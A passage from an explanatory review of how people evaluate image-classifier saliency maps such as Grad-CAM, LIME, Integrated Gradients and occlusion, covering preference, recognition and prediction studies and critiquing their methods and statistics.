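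The comprehensibility scores were much closer. Nine clinicians scored Grad-CAM at 4 or 5, and six scored LIME that high. A choice between two maps doesn't show how strong the preference is. All 26 clinicians could choose Grad-CAM even if each found it only slightly clearer. The paper also mistakenly reports that 22 clinicians scored Grad-CAM at 3 or more and five scored it lower, which adds up to 27 instead of 26. For the CT scans, it describes the Grad-CAM maps as coming from one network and the LIME maps from another, so the clinicians may have been comparing networks as well as methods.

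The clinicians' reasons are more informative than their scores. LIME's pictures greyed out everything the method rated as unimportant, and some clinicians feared this would hide essential details or bias their reading. Others said it highlighted areas that didn't matter. One explained a low score with "I am more familiar with the basic image". Clinicians who gave Grad-CAM low scores said the heatmaps were unfamiliar, marked the wrong areas or distracted from the scan.

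Some of these complaints concern the display. LIME can outline regions on an untouched scan instead of greying out the rest, and the clinicians might have scored that version differently. Eleven clinicians reported more trust in the AI after seeing the maps, twelve were unsure and three reported no change. In their 2025 comparison, Kares and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction or trust between the maps.

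### Heatmaps against similar pictures

In a much larger study, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues offered people an alternative to heatmaps. They collected 4,970 answers from 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each question, workers saw an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better explanation.

The study included LIME but used Grad-CAM++ instead of Grad-CAM. It also covered plain gradients, SHAP (which shares out credit using Shapley values from game theory) and Anchor, which looks for parts of the input that are enough to determine the prediction. The sixth style showed the training examples that produced the most similar activity in the network's last convolutional layer, rather than marking anything. The table shows how often people chose each style when it was one of the two options.

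| Explanation | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeat recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Plain gradients | 39.4% | not tested | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

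On images, people preferred Grad-CAM++ and LIME about equally, given the margin of error of 4.5 points on each method's win rate. Both win rates would be higher without the comparisons against training examples, which won nearly every time. If each method lost to the examples nine times out of ten, Grad-CAM++ won about 61% of its other comparisons and LIME about 57%.

LIME did far better on text, where it colours whole words, which are already units of meaning. Jeyakumar and colleagues think LIME's reliance on segmentation contributed to its weaker result on images.

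The popularity of the examples shows that people can prefer an explanation that doesn't reveal what the network relied on. Three photographs of similar ships make the answer "ship" look reasonable, but they don't show whether the network used the hull or the sea. The task was also easy, since people could usually see for themselves what the photograph showed. Jeyakumar and colleagues say that their results show which explanations appeal to people without machine-learning knowledge, not which are inherently superior.

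### The question a reader brings

When participants are asked which explanation is "better", each has to decide what needs explaining. Annamalai and RamaParvathy (2026) asked a more specific question in *SACX*. They showed each of their 45 participants 20 photographs that contained both the class the model had predicted and a rival class, such as a dog and a cat. If the model had predicted "dog", participants chose the heatmap that better showed where the image lacked the features that would make it look like a cat.

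Participants chose between a Grad-CAM map for the rival class and a new map that compares each part of the image with typical features of that class and marks where those features are missing. On average, they chose the new map 63.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 56.1% to 71.7%).

The Grad-CAM map helps answer almost the opposite question. In this photograph it would probably highlight the cat, which is useful to a developer who wonders why the cat score was so high, but of little use to one who wonders what kept "cat" from being the top prediction. The same map can therefore deserve a good rating from one reader and a bad one from another. If researchers don't tell participants which question the map is meant to answer, the average rating combines the two.

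The participants still disagreed when the question was stated. The percentage of photographs on which each person chose the new map had a standard deviation of 26 points, compared with the roughly 11 expected if everyone had been equally likely to choose it each time. Of the 45 participants, 16 did not choose the new map on most of their photographs. Perhaps some of them took the question to mean "where is the cat?".

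A simpler possible explanation for the 63.9% is that people ignored the question and picked whichever map marked the predicted animal. The new map gives extra weight to areas that support the predicted class, so in this example it would tend to mark the dog. Adding the ordinary Grad-CAM map for "dog" as a third option would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

### Integrated Gradients and occlusion

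*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) covers nine methods, including Integrated Gradients. The participants knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Each survey drew 20 to 25 responses, and all the maps came from VGG-16 networks.

In two of the three experiments, participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. In one, they saw maps for a misclassified animal and rated how well the maps justified the mistake. In the other, they rated whether the maps for several photographs of one bird species marked similar parts. In the third experiment, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of the network's top four labels, and had to pick the one for the true class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

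| Experiment | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps justify the mistake | 3.22 | 3.11 | 3.36 |
| Maps of one species mark similar parts | 3.22 | 3.82 | 4.51 |
| Picked the map for the true class | 43.9% | 22.2% | 23.7% |

FullGrad, which combines gradients from many layers, was rated the most consistent method by a wide margin. Yet people picked the map for the true class no more often than chance with either FullGrad or Integrated Gradients. They did best at this task with Grad-CAM, which had the lowest consistency rating. One possible reason is that a method that always outlines the whole bird will look consistent even if people can't tell from its maps which species each one is for. The picking test is also imperfect, since a network may use the same part of an animal as evidence for several labels.

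*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 crowd workers used maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to judge whether a network relied more on an image or on a caption written into the image. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they had understood a map.

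The SHAP result in the crowd study may be the closest thing to a lay rating of Integrated Gradients. For images, Jeyakumar and colleagues used a version of SHAP that averages a calculation like Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and people chose it least often of the six styles. Occlusion appears in none of these studies, and there are almost no ratings of whether lay readers find its blocks clear or confusing.

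### Why a liked map may not be an understood one

Many studies measure understanding by asking people whether they agree with a single statement. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience whether a plain gradient map gave "sufficient information to understand the model's decision". Agreement shows that participants felt informed, but the study did not test what they had learned.

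People can find a diagnosis with no explanation more understandable than one with a heatmap. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), a box drawn around the relevant area scored 3.67 for understandability, no explanation scored 3.24 and a heatmap scored 2.73. A diagnosis on its own is easy to read, but the same participants gave it only 1.85 for completeness, so they knew that it gave them little information about the AI.

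The choice of images can also make a method look better. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) compared its method with Grad-CAM on 250 photographs from the five classes that the network recognised best. Thirteen people who knew nothing about deep learning were told the correct class and chose the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ won about 44% of the comparisons and Grad-CAM 22%, and the rest were ties. The paper presents this as evidence of greater trust in the model, but people judged only how well the maps described the object, and they had hardly any chance to see the model fail on these photographs.

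People may prefer maps that outline the object they expect to see, which would distort all of these results. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest, for example, that people might prefer a map that highlights an aeroplane even when the network relied on the sky. *MorphoSHAP* encouraged this preference by asking participants which heatmaps best helped them understand the class, rather than the model. Researchers show the same preference when they judge maps by eye. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a severe case of confirmation bias" to approve of Integrated Gradients maps because they highlight what we would look at ourselves.

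Even a test with right answers can reward people for choosing the most plausible maps. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people without AI expertise to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. The test covered Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. All three classifiers gave the same answers on five images, so only their maps differed. But the researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers produced more reasonable maps, so participants could succeed by judging plausibility. That approach would fail with a classifier that gets good results from a shortcut.

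People's expectations are sometimes a useful guide to what a model relies on. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* found that maps of human attention were in most cases more faithful than existing heatmaps for two models that locate objects, but not for image classifiers.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of ratings. Its 24 annotators, all in India and aged 19 to 37, took a course on deep learning and explanation methods before giving 633,000 ratings of 20 methods. These included Grad-CAM and LIME but not Integrated Gradients or plain occlusion, and were applied to models that included a convolutional network and vision transformers. LIME, which lost in the LEGO and chest studies, was often among the annotators' favourites. The methods were hard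 to rank overall because their scores depended so much on the network.

The annotators rated the explanations higher for understanding (3.46 out of 5) than for trust (2.82). Both ratings were almost unrelated to faithfulness, as measured by covering pixels, with correlations no higher than 0.11. Flaws in the covering tests could hide some of the connection, but ratings this weakly related to faithfulness can't be used to measure it.

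Fifteen annotators drew boxes around the parts of an image that supported the label. Their ratings of the maps were related to the amount of importance outside the boxes, but not noticeably to the amount inside. This also complicates the idea that people simply like maps that mark what they expect. The annotators didn't find compact maps easier to understand and, if anything, rated them slightly lower.

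Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings and used it to adjust the maps of RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image. Giving the predicted ratings some influence made the maps a little more precise. When the researchers used only the predicted ratings, without the classifier's scores, the maps marked some areas the classifier had not used and left out others that it had.

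## Whether people can recognise the object or class from the highlighted parts

In recognition tests, researchers ask people questions that have a right answer, rather than which map they like. Most of these tests hide the photograph except for the parts with the highest scores in the map, and people name what they see. If the map highlights a husky's face, people should be able to name the dog from very little of the picture. In other versions, people see the whole photograph with a heatmap and have to identify which class the heatmap is for.

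### A guessing game with Grad-CAM and LIME

*Eye into AI* (Morrison, Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested Grad-CAM and LIME with an online game. The 50 players lived in the United States, and 70% did not consider themselves knowledgeable about AI. The game used 39 photographs that the convolutional network GoogLeNet had labelled correctly, each showing a single object, such as a parrot or a train.

Players first saw one piece of a photograph, covering about a tenth of its pixels, and tried to name the object. Every ten seconds another piece appeared, up to four in total. For Grad-CAM, the first piece was the 10% of pixels with the highest values, and for LIME, it was the superpixel with the largest weight. Players could guess as often as they liked and earned more points for using fewer pieces.

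Each method also had a random control. For LIME, the control was a random selection of the photograph's superpixels. For Grad-CAM, the researchers chose the pieces using the heatmap of a different photograph, for example by laying the heatmap of a bell pepper over the parrot.

After seeing one piece of the image, 54% of players had guessed correctly with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME, compared with 8% and 6% for the controls. The parts highlighted by both methods were therefore far easier to recognise than parts chosen by chance.

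The gap between Grad-CAM and LIME is less certain. Morrison and colleagues found it statistically significant (p = 0.03), but their test estimated chance variation from all six conditions in the game, including four in which few players guessed correctly from the first piece. In a comparison of these two methods alone, a gap as large as 27 versus 18 correct answers out of 50 would occur by chance about 7% of the time (ignoring that the same people played both). When the researchers counted guesses made with up to four pieces, the difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

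By the time four pieces were uncovered, even LIME's lead over a random choice had shrunk. LIME still did better than its own control, but not significantly better than the Grad-CAM control (p = 0.25). Four pieces show about 40% of a photograph, and people can sometimes recognise the object from a region that large even if it was selected using another photograph's heatmap.

People can misidentify an object from the pieces LIME highlights. A player who saw the top piece of a photograph of a train guessed "boat", then "house" and "school" as more pieces appeared, and recognised the train only when the fourth appeared. Another player, shown four pieces of broccoli, guessed lettuce and spinach.

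The game also included feature visualisations, synthetic pictures that strongly activate one part of the network. They do not show any of the photograph, and only ten of the 50 players guessed correctly from them.

In another part of the game, players saw a whole photograph and, in random order, the five pieces of it that the method ranked highest and the five it ranked lowest. They chose the four pieces they thought would best help someone else guess the object. The top five made up 86% of their choices with Grad-CAM and 68.5% with LIME, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Almost everyone included the top-ranked piece (98% with Grad-CAM and 92% with LIME).

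This agreement measures plausibility, because players chose the pieces that looked most like a parrot to them and had no information about how GoogLeNet recognised parrots. Grad-CAM's task may also have been easier, because its five lowest pieces are the coolest parts of the heatmap, which are mostly background in a photograph of a single object.

### Uncovering a photograph in order of importance

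*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test, with about 3,200 crowd workers. The test covers only one of the four methods, Grad-CAM. The workers saw 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals, with maps from the convolutional network ResNet-50.

Each photograph started with 5% of its pixels visible. Workers chose a label from a list or answered "I don't know". If they were wrong or unsure, the program uncovered the next most important pixels. The score in the table is the share of correct answers, averaged over all levels of visibility from none of the photograph to all of it.

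| Method that chose the order | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random order | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on both sets, even when the researchers used only a small part of the answers. Lu and colleagues found this counterintuitive because guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad maps, viewed on their own, trace the outlines of objects more accurately. But an outline uncovers only a thin line of the photograph, while a Grad-CAM blob uncovers a whole ear or a slice of cake.

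Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed in the scrambling tests described earlier, came second. Workers recognised animals well from the pixels it highlighted, even though those pixels depended little on what the network had learned about animals. A method can therefore score well in this kind of test without explaining much about the network.

### Occlusion's blocks

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to test occlusion on people. The researchers slid a black patch 32 pixels wide across each image in steps of 8 pixels and measured how a ResNet-50 network responded. They also tested LRP and ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with examples it has learned. For comparison, they used maps from an earlier game in which people had marked the parts they thought identified the object.

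The study used 102 photographs from 17 classes, including bald eagles, school buses and sports cars. Each photograph began almost black, and more of it appeared every four seconds for a minute while participants typed their answers. Seventy-six people registered and together completed 3,836 rounds. Many of those who filled in a survey had a background in computer science.

| Source of the map | Rounds with a correct answer | Average number of pixels shown |
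|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| People | 81% | 3,007 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |

Occlusion had the lowest recognition rate and did particularly badly on rockets, but when it worked, it needed few pixels. Among the three automatic methods, it needed the fewest pixels on 50 of the 102 photographs, compared with 35 for LRP and 17 for ProtoPNet. This suggests that occlusion's blocks tended either to land on a telling part of the object straight away or to miss it.

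ProtoPNet's lead is hard to interpret because the researchers let it uncover up to a sixth of each photograph but limited occlusion and LRP to a tenth unless the human map for that photograph covered more. The experiment also had no random control, so it can't show how much better occlusion's blocks are than randomly placed ones. Participants had only 17 possible answers, which they could look up in a table, so some photographs may have been easy to guess from a patch of yellow paint or blue water.

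Occlusion's maps had almost no correlation with the human maps, and in some cases the correlation was slightly negative. People could thus recognise most of the objects from parts that other people would not have chosen. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods offer a "nearly equivalent depth of understanding", but participants showed only that they understood the photograph. They never had to say anything about the network, such as which other label it might have given.

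### Objects, rooms and landscapes

Most of these photographs show one clear object. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) tested other kinds of scene, using 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. The researchers used Grad-CAM and XRAI, the region-based version of Integrated Gradients, to make maps from a ResNet-152 network. They also used two kinds of human map, one from eye-tracking and one from outlines that people had drawn around the relevant area.

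Participants read a label, such as "desert", then saw the highest-ranked 5% of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether it matched the label. In the first experiment, a wrong label could come from any other class, so participants could often rule it out by colour alone. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, paired each scene with its closest alternative. For example, participants saw part of an office after reading either "office" or "dining room". Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The table shows the error rates in this harder version.

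| Scene | Grad-CAM | XRAI | Eye-tracking | Drawn outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 15.0% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Offices and dining rooms | 6.0% | 16.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 15.0% | 19.4% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than all the other methods. It tended to highlight the lower part of the building and leave the lamp or sails at the top hidden. For rooms, XRAI was significantly worse. It tended to highlight uniform areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a dark computer screen, which are hard to recognise without the rest of the office. Grad-CAM often highlighted the dishes on the dining table. For landscapes, the difference between Grad-CAM and XRAI was not significant.

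Response times followed a similar pattern. People took about 1.3 seconds to respond to XRAI's pieces of rooms and just under a second for Grad-CAM's. Later, 32 participants rated how well each piece showed its class on a scale from 1 to 10. XRAI scored 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for rooms, while Grad-CAM scored 6.7 for objects and 7.2 for rooms.

A ranking of methods based only on photographs of single objects may therefore be wrong for other pictures. The range of objects in Dresden was also narrow, since both kinds were tall buildings whose most distinctive part was at the top. Grad-CAM might have done better with objects that are equally recognisable from any side.

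Müller and colleagues did not test people with pieces covering more than 5% of the photograph, so XRAI's poor result for rooms may apply only to very small pieces. When they gave the same small pieces to the ResNet-152 network, its five most likely labels never included the right kind of room. With larger pieces, the network recognised rooms best from XRAI's selections. Once these covered more than 30% of the photograph, the correct label was among the network's top five about 90% of the time.

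### Working out which class a map is for

A photograph often contains more than one object that a network could name, so a reader needs to know which one a map explains. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this when they introduced Grad-CAM. They showed 43 crowd workers maps of photographs containing objects from two categories and asked which category each map showed. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

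Workers in the experiment saw Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the location from the plain Grad-CAM heatmap with fine detail from guided backpropagation. The improvement of 17 percentage points suggests that the location helped. But the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with the blurred heatmap alone, although it is sometimes taken as evidence for Grad-CAM heatmaps in general. Even with the sharper version, workers were wrong nearly 40% of the time.

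Samuel and colleagues did test plain Grad-CAM. In their experiment described in the previous section, people picked the true class's map from four more often than chance with Grad-CAM (43.9%), but not with Integrated Gradients. A contrastive method that subtracts the evidence for other classes came second, at 35.8%, and plain gradients reached 31.7%. Grad-CAM came last in the consistency ratings, but those used a different network and photographs of birds.

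Across methods, people also did better with giant pandas, gorillas and tigers than with humpback whales, polar bears and rhinoceroses. Participants could see the whole photograph, so their best strategy was probably to choose the map that covered the animal most neatly. This works only if the maps for the wrong labels mark other parts of the photograph. The maps for "leopard" and "tiger" might both reasonably mark the same animal's coat.

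A newer experiment moves the question to vision-language models, which compare an image with a written label. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, point out that a heatmap for "cat" can light up a dog when there is no cat in the picture. These models turn every label into a list of numbers, or vector, and related labels have similar vectors. If two vectors **a** and **b** have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, then:

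**b** = cos θ · **a** + **r**

Here **r** is the part of **b** that has nothing in common with **a**. If a method's map depends roughly linearly on the label's vector, the map for **b** contains a copy of the map for **a**, scaled by cos θ. In one widely used kind of model, cos θ averages 0.59 across pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. If "dog" and "sheep" were an average pair, the sheep map for a photograph with only a dog in it would contain the dog map at 59% strength. Many programs rescale the map's colours, which could make this copy look as vivid as the original.

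The proposed correction removes from a label's vector whatever it shares with a list of other labels, then makes the map from what is left. Bilgiç and colleagues tested it on 200 people from 21 countries with 50 photographs, each containing at least two objects. Participants saw a heatmap and chose the object the model was focusing on, or "none of them". Some heatmaps were for objects that weren't in the photograph. The test covered five methods, including Grad-CAM but not Integrated Gradients, occlusion or LIME.

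Accuracy differed significantly between the methods. The correction significantly improved accuracy, and it also raised people's confidence in their answers and their ratings of how well the heatmaps worked. But for this experiment the researchers built the list of other labels from the two objects in each photograph and one absent object, so the correction was tailored to nearly the same choice that participants faced. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar photograph would not have such a list.

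The correction also helped when a language model wrote the lists, in separate measurements without readers. For Grad-CAM on CLIP, a common vision-language model, it raised from 65% to 72% the chance that a pixel on the named object scored higher than a pixel elsewhere or one in the map for an absent object. The corrected maps still mark many pixels wrongly.

### Patches against scattered pixels

The main objection to recognition tests is that a connected patch is easier to recognise than scattered pixels, even if both carry the same evidence for the network. Five per cent of a photograph 224 pixels square is about 2,500 pixels. Together they would form a square 50 pixels wide, which might show a husky's eye and part of its muzzle. If the same pixels were spread evenly over the photograph, viewers would see only one pixel in twenty and could not make out an edge or a tuft of fur. Recognition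 tests therefore put methods whose scores vary from pixel to pixel, such as Integrated Gradients, at a disadvantage regardless of whether their scores are right.

Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM probably did best because its coarse grid produces mostly connected regions. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the fine detail in pixel-level maps may have been counterproductive.

The crowd study also contains some evidence for it, from tests that used the network instead of the workers. When Lu and colleagues showed ResNet-50 only the top-ranked pixels of the food photographs, its average accuracy was 0.669 with Grad-CAM and 0.340 with guided backpropagation. They also tested removing the top-ranked pixels, which should make accuracy fall quickly if the method is good. Guided backpropagation did best on this test, with an average accuracy of 0.060, and Grad-CAM did worst, with 0.159. Removing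 pixels at random lowered accuracy more (to 0.140) than removing the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest.

Grain explains this reversal well. A patch keeps its texture when shown alone, and removing it leaves the texture of the rest of the photograph intact. Scattered pixels show little on their own, but removing them leaves holes all over the photograph. Grain therefore affects the network's results too, so agreement between people and a network on a recognition test does not rule out its influence.

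Connectedness can't fully explain how well people recognise objects, however. In *Eye into AI*, the Grad-CAM control used patches of the same general kind, and only 8% of players recognised the object from the first one. Grad-CAM and XRAI both produce connected regions, yet in the Dresden study each did better than the other on some scenes. The eye-tracking maps in that study consisted of separate blobs, and people found them about as easy as the drawn outlines. People seem to cope well with fragments as long as each one is large enough to show something. A blob around the point where someone looked is much larger than a single pixel, so this result is little evidence of how well people cope with speckle.

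The shape of the pieces may also explain part of LIME's result. A large superpixel may contain only plain fur or sky, and XRAI's dark computer screens were similarly uniform. Grad-CAM's regions ignore the edges in the photograph, so one region can include an eye, an ear and some background. If shape does matter here, LIME's 36% partly reflects the segmentation algorithm, and a different algorithm could change that figure even if the classifier stayed the same.

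Even if the patches were compared fairly, maps would still score better in these tests for landing on the object. The control in *Eye into AI* shows that Grad-CAM's patches were better placed than borrowed ones, but a program that simply found the parrot's head, without access to GoogLeNet, would probably have done as well. In the Dresden study, hand-drawn outlines of lighthouses and windmills led to far fewer errors than Grad-CAM, although the people who drew them knew nothing about the network.

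If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful map will reveal snow, players will guess "ski slope", and the method will lose points even though it correctly showed what the network used. *Eye into AI* was very unlikely to include such a case, because it used only clear photographs that the network had labelled correctly and told players to guess the original image. Morrison and colleagues recommend that future studies include misclassified images and ask players which class the AI predicted. Dawoud and colleagues add that showing only the top-ranked 10% to 15% of a photograph may remove evidence that the network used a shortcut.

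Background can also help people recognise what an image shows, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people recognised scenes from fewer pieces when the pieces were chosen using a network's map than when other people chose them. Those people had chosen mostly pieces of the main object, while the pieces chosen using the map included more of the object's surroundings. A map can therefore score higher for showing the sea around a lighthouse, whether or not the sea affected the network's answer.

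To separate the effect of grain from that of content, an experiment would have to give every method the same grain. Müller and colleagues suggest turning the scores of a pixel-level method such as Integrated Gradients into the same soft blobs as the eye-tracking maps before cutting out the top 5%. They propose showing the resulting pictures to the network, but they could also be shown to people. A patch of equal size from another part of the same object would be a stricter control than a random patch, because it would show whether the highlighted part of a husky, for example, is easier to recognise than the rest of the dog.

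## Whether the maps help people predict what the model will do

Someone who recognises a parrot from a few highlighted patches may still not know how the model would label the next photograph. Forward simulation tests whether people can predict those labels. They study a sample of the model's answers, with or without maps, and then predict its answers for new images. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's label, even when that label is wrong. For example, someone who has worked out that a model relies on snow to identify wolves should predict "wolf" for a husky on a ski slope.

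### A classifier that relied on snow

In the best-known experiment in this area, people were asked to describe a model's rule rather than predict its next answer. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

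The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME maps and answered again.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned the snow only after they had seen the maps. That is a large change, and any developer would want to know about this shortcut. But no group saw the photographs twice without maps, so some of the students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. No one saw maps of a sound classifier either, so trust could have fallen partly because LIME's cut-out pieces make any classifier look odd.

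Snow is also an easy case for LIME because it fills large superpixels and has an everyday name. A reader who sees little but snow left in the picture hardly has to interpret anything. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the scenario had only two classes and one obvious bias, so the result may not apply to networks with many classes.

### Learning with maps, predicting without them

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked for the predictions themselves. They collected answers from 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested three of the four methods: Grad-CAM, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Each worker dealt with one of three pairs of classes:

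- Huskies and wolves. The researchers trained a convolutional network on biased photographs, much as Ribeiro and colleagues had, so that it went by the background.
- Leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by their shape. The network seemed to rely on fine details, either the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a ResNet-50 network often confused.

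Each worker first studied five photographs with the network's labels and, in most groups, one type of map. The worker then predicted the network's labels for seven new photographs without maps, and could still look at the five examples. Each worker completed three rounds, for a total of 15 examples and 21 predictions.

Hiding the maps during the test keeps them from giving away the answer. If a method lit up the left half of every image the network labelled "husky" and the right half of every image it labelled "wolf", people who could see the maps would predict perfectly without understanding the network. The researchers also balanced the animal photographs so that the network was wrong half the time, which means workers who simply named the animal they saw would score 50%.

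One group saw no maps, and another saw a control map that marked whatever naturally catches the eye in a photograph and did not depend on the network. The control tested whether a coloured overlay of any kind would help, perhaps by making people look more carefully.

Colin and colleagues measure usefulness as a ratio:

Usefulness after K examples = P(ψᴷ(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁰(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's label for photograph x, ψᴷ(x) is the prediction of someone who studied K examples with maps, and ψ⁰(x) is the prediction of someone who studied the same examples without maps. A ratio of 1 means the maps made no difference. For huskies and wolves, workers who had seen five Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of the labels correctly, compared with 55.7% without maps, so the ratio was 1.39. It was 1.29 after ten examples and 1.34 after fifteen. The paper combines the three ratios into one figure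 for each method, which is close to their average.

The highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without maps. On the leaves, the group without maps correctly predicted about 75% of the labels, so perfect predictions would give a ratio of only 1.33. A ratio of 1.10 would therefore represent different amounts of progress on the leaves and on the huskies.

The results also cover only workers who showed they could follow the task. The analysis includes the 723 who passed a practice round with cats, a quiz on the instructions, and a check in each test that repeated a photograph whose label was still available. There were about 30 workers for each type of map and pair of classes. Non-experts who had not been screened this way might find the same maps less useful.

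### Large gains on huskies, small ones on leaves, none on foxes

The first row below gives the average share of labels that people predicted correctly without maps. The other rows give usefulness ratios, with a p-value wherever the gain over the group without maps was statistically significant.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map (share correct) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
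| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 (p < 0.001) | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 (p = 0.01) | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 (p = 0.03) | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 (p = 0.034) | 1.13 (p = 0.007) | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 (p = 0.004) | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM's result on photographs of huskies and wolves is the best evidence in these studies that one of the four methods can teach people how a network behaves. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted about 82% of the network's labels, or roughly four more photographs out of 21 than people who had seen no maps. They also finished sooner than people who had seen any other kind of map. Occlusion maps helped people predict just under three more photographs out of 21.

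On the leaves, people predicted 83.4% of the labels after seeing Integrated Gradients maps and 82.6% after seeing either Grad-CAM or occlusion maps. Over 21 photographs, that difference is about a sixth of one photograph per person, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Integrated Gradients works and the other two don't. The significance tests compare each group with the group without maps, and with 30 people per group, a tiny difference can put one result just inside the 5% limit and another just outside it. Ranking the methods would require comparing them with each other, and an advantage of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

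The same caution applies to the huskies, where the gain of 1.15 for Integrated Gradients was not statistically significant. Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients is much larger here, at about 11 points, but the paper reports only comparisons with the group that saw no maps.

On the leaves, the maps helped largely by letting people learn faster. After five examples, people with Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients maps were about 12 points ahead of people without maps. After fifteen, the lead had shrunk to 4 points for Grad-CAM and 7 for Integrated Gradients, because people without maps had learned a good deal from the labels alone. On the huskies, Grad-CAM's lead stayed at around 20 points throughout.

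Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains which maps did best. A field of snow is large, so a blurry or blocky map marks it well, whereas plain gradients break it up into specks that look like many separate clues. Leaf veins are fine, and plain gradients, which were among the least useful maps on the huskies, were among the most useful on the leaves. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to pick out a vein, and so were the occlusion patches in this experiment, which were each a tenth of the image wide. The explanation fits how the methods work, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the coarse maps did almost as well on the leaves.

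The paper also concludes from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because the control maps made people's predictions slightly worse for the animals but slightly better for the leaves, and differences this small could be chance. The control maps do show that drawing attention to part of a photograph is not enough to produce Grad-CAM's gain on the huskies.

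### Where, not what

No map significantly improved or worsened people's predictions on the foxes. An earlier ImageNet study by Shen and Huang, which Colin and colleagues cite, also found that such maps didn't help people.

Colin and colleagues blame a limit of all attribution maps, which show where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a map marks snow behind one animal and grass behind another, the reader can infer the rule from the location. If it marks the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, the reader still has to find out whether the network responded to their length, width or colour, and a more accurate map of the ears would not help.

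To test this account, they cut out the parts of the photographs that each method marked as most important for each class and measured how similar the parts from the two classes looked. They scored similarity as 1 minus LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network that roughly follows human judgements of how different two images look.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
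| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |

Across all the methods and pairs of classes, the maps tended to be less useful when similarity was greater. The researchers suggest that maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity, no matter how faithful or simple they are.

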